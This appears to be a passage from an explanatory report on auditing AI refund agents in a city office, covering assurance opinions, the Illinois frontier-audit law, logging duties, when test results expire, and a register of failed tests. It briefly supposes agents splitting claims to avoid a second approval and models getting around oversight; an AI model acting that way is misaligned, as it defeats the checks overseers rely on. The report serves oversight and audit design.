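| May, with 60 known breaches | "In our opinion, except for the 60 payments listed, the office made its May payments under valid grants in all material respects." | "Except for the 60 payments listed, we found nothing to make us believe that the office's May payments lacked valid grants in any material respect." |
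| A month with no known breaches | "In our opinion, the office made its payments under valid grants in all material respects." | "From the work we did, we found nothing to make us believe that the office's payments lacked valid grants in any material respect." |

The May wording applies if the practitioner considers the effect of the 60 breaches to be contained. If the breaches undermine the whole statement, the practitioner gives an adverse conclusion, which is that the office did not make its payments under valid grants. Which conclusion applies is a matter of professional judgement, so two competent practitioners could word the same findings differently.

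Even a favourable conclusion is not a guarantee. The phrase "in all material respects" allows breaches too small to matter to the report's readers. A practitioner who found a single $5 refund without a grant might still give a clean opinion, although that refund contradicts the claim that every payment had a grant. Reasonable assurance also, by definition, leaves some risk of error.

Limited assurance leaves a greater risk that breaches go undetected. A practitioner who checked only 100 of May's payments, chosen at random, would have about a 55 percent chance of finding none of the 60 breaches. The practitioner could honestly report finding no breaches even though the office had broken its promise 60 times.

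If the register for one week in May were missing, the practitioner would instead have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. These outcomes resemble the verdict of "undecidable", but Zhao does not present the three verdicts as assurance opinions and does not address materiality, sampling or the auditor's independence. The office therefore shouldn't advertise a verdict of "supported" as professional assurance.

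The practitioner can also give separate conclusions at different levels. The refund office might seek reasonable assurance about its grants, where the evidence is strong, and limited assurance about its explanations.

### What the Illinois audits will cover

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California and New York have similar safety laws that don't require audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay before audits begin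 gives people time to build the auditing expertise the law needs.

The audit rules described here come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the signed act, but its core audit wording matches what DLA Piper (2026) quotes from the act. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and the state also gets the redacted version.

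These rules remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The developer also writes much of what the auditor checks. The law lists topics that a safety framework must cover, but the developer decides how to address them and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass. However, the framework is public, so outsiders can see how demanding it is, and the developer must publish a justification for any material change.

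Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and Wilson Sonsini notes that private parties have no right to sue under it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue.

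The Illinois audit concerns frontier developers and would not test the three promises for an individual deployed system. It examines a developer's framework for catastrophic risks, for which the law sets the same thresholds of death, injury and damage as California's SB 53. The closest requirement to the promises is to address models that get around oversight, but that covers the developer's internal use of its own models. A developer could pass the audit even if a refund agent built on its model paid out public money every day without a grant. A city therefore can't treat its supplier's audit as evidence about its own payments.

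### How developers and deployers share the duties

The Singapore Consensus, the 2026 statement of research priorities by Bengio and colleagues, has a companion report that deals more directly with deployed agents. It defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a task and afterwards. It divides the work as follows:

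- The developer of an agent builds logging that captures its inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected. The developer also gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, adapts the logging to that use, protects the logs from tampering, and sets up alerts.
- If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps their records consistent across agents and organisations.

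In the constructed example, the agents' supplier has the first duty and the city has the second. The third could fall to either, so their contract has to specify who takes it on. Bengio and colleagues also assign outside evaluators to test, in realistic and changing conditions, whether an agent meets its release criteria.

This division leaves a gap because the practical guidance on auditability doesn't require anyone to keep an independent record. Protection against tampering preserves a log's integrity, but a city that followed the guidance exactly could still have 15 payments missing from its log. The advice on monitoring is stricter and requires checks for changes in an agent's behaviour to run independently of the agent instead of relying on its reports.

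Bengio and colleagues describe the Consensus as a scientific agreement, not a policy document. If the city wants its supplier to accept these duties, it has to put them in the contract.

### Why a result expires

A result about a past event still holds after the system changes. If complete records show that a payment on 14 May had no grant, that remains true whatever the city installs in June. But people use tests of the agents or the detector to predict how the system will behave later, and those predictions may fail once something changes.

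An assurance report is similarly limited because the practitioner has no duty to do further checks after the date of the report. A clean report on May therefore provides no assurance about July, although the practitioner must respond appropriately to facts that emerge later and might have changed the conclusion.

Even rearranging the same parts can change a system's decisions. Han gave 32 constructed financial cases to a small language model, first as a single agent and then as ten agents arranged in layers, where later agents worked from the reports of earlier ones. The model, the cases and the settings that control randomness stayed the same. Each arrangement repeated its usual decision on every case, but the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32. The experiment shows why the office shouldn't carry test results over from one arrangement to another, though it doesn't show how much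 a refund agent's decisions would change.

A result can also expire when nobody touches the software. Suppose the constructed detector misses 1 percent of payments without a grant and 20 percent of claims that an agent has split to avoid a second approval. If split claims make up 5 percent of all breaches, the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

If their share rises to 40 percent, the rate becomes

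0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%.

The detector works exactly as before, but the office now misses more than four times as large a share of its breaches.

Han argues that institutions should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the provider's controls change, rather than on a fixed schedule. Bengio and colleagues similarly want model developers to announce material changes, such as further training, and deployers to recheck their agents' credentials afterwards.

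This approach depends on the office learning about each change, but a provider may not announce a change, and a gradual shift in the workload has no specific date. The office could therefore rerun a small fixed set of cases every week and all its tests once a year, even if it knows of no change.

An update by one provider could also make results out of date in many organisations at once. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two systems evaluated between 77.7 and 90.0 percent of the automated decisions each year. Many lenders therefore depend on the same systems, but Han did not test whether their audits would fail at the same time.

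### A schedule for retesting

The refund office can decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change:

| What changes | Tests to repeat | Results that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind the agents | Explanations, the agents' behaviour after refusals, and officials' reliance on their recommendations | Checkpoint tests in which testers sent the orders themselves |
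| The arrangement of agents, or their instructions | The same tests, and the limits on what one agent can pass to another | The same checkpoint tests |
| A tool, program or connection | The route inventory and its tests, and the completeness of the log for the new tool | Reporting drills |
| The refund rules | The checkpoint, the detector and the explanations, wherever they use the changed rule | Reporting drills |
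| Credentials or permissions | Routes open to those accounts, and who can issue grants | The detector's miss rate |
| The checkpoint | Its verdicts, including on simultaneous orders, and every route that relies on it | Explanations |
| The detector | Its miss rate, its false alarms and its morning message | Route tests |
| The number or kind of claims | Miss rates, and planted requests in the officials' queue | Route tests |
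| Reviewers, recipients or addresses | Reporting drills | Checkpoint and route tests |

Matching payments to grants isn't in the table because the office has to repeat it every month in any case. If a change also affects something in the right-hand column, that result expires too. For example, if the detector is itself a language model, replacing that model makes its miss rate out of date.

The schedule works only if every result is recorded with the versions it applies to. To check that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented, Zhao suggests that the records of each run identify the model, the descriptions of its tools, and controls such as the approval step, and that these be compared with the versions in force. The refund office could attach the same details to each test result. If the versions no longer match, it would know that the result may have expired.

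An urgent security repair can't wait for a full set of tests. The office could install it, test the affected routes the same day, and withdraw the related claims until it finishes the remaining tests.

### Keeping failed tests on the record

It is good practice to repeat a test after a repair, but not to keep repeating it until it passes by chance. A detector that misses 1 percent of breaches has about a 5 percent chance of flagging every breach in a planted set of 300. If the constructed office tried 14 new sets of that size, it would have about an even chance of at least one perfect run. If it published only that run, every figure would be accurate, but readers would overestimate the detector.

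The office can prevent this by keeping a register of tests with internal audit, which doesn't run the agents:

1. Before each test, the testers register its date, the versions under test, the number of cases and the result that counts as a pass.
2. Internal audit numbers the entry, and nobody may delete it. If the testers stop early, the entry shows how far they got and why they stopped.
3. A failure stays open until someone has found the cause and repaired it.
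4. The retest includes the cases that failed and new ones of the same kind. With only the old cases, the developer could repair those and nothing else.
5. The office publishes the failure, the repair and the retest together.

Zhu and Chang's signed list of test runs served the same purpose.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty, for instance because a grant the testers planted as expired was still valid. Someone outside the tested team should then decide whether to discard the result, and the register should keep both the result and the reason for the decision.

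ISAE 3000 sets comparable rules for professional auditors. They must consider evidence both for and against the statement, and document how they dealt with significant information that conflicts with their conclusion. If the client changes the terms of the job, they can't disregard evidence gathered before the change.

These duties don't necessarily reveal a test that the office ran and concealed before the practitioner arrived. The practitioner must ask the client to confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of, but a dishonest client could sign this falsely. The practitioner can compare the client's answer with the numbered register.

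The city could also dismiss an auditor who was about to report a failure and hire another. Internal audit should therefore register every outside engagement when it begins, so that those that end without a conclusion are also on record.
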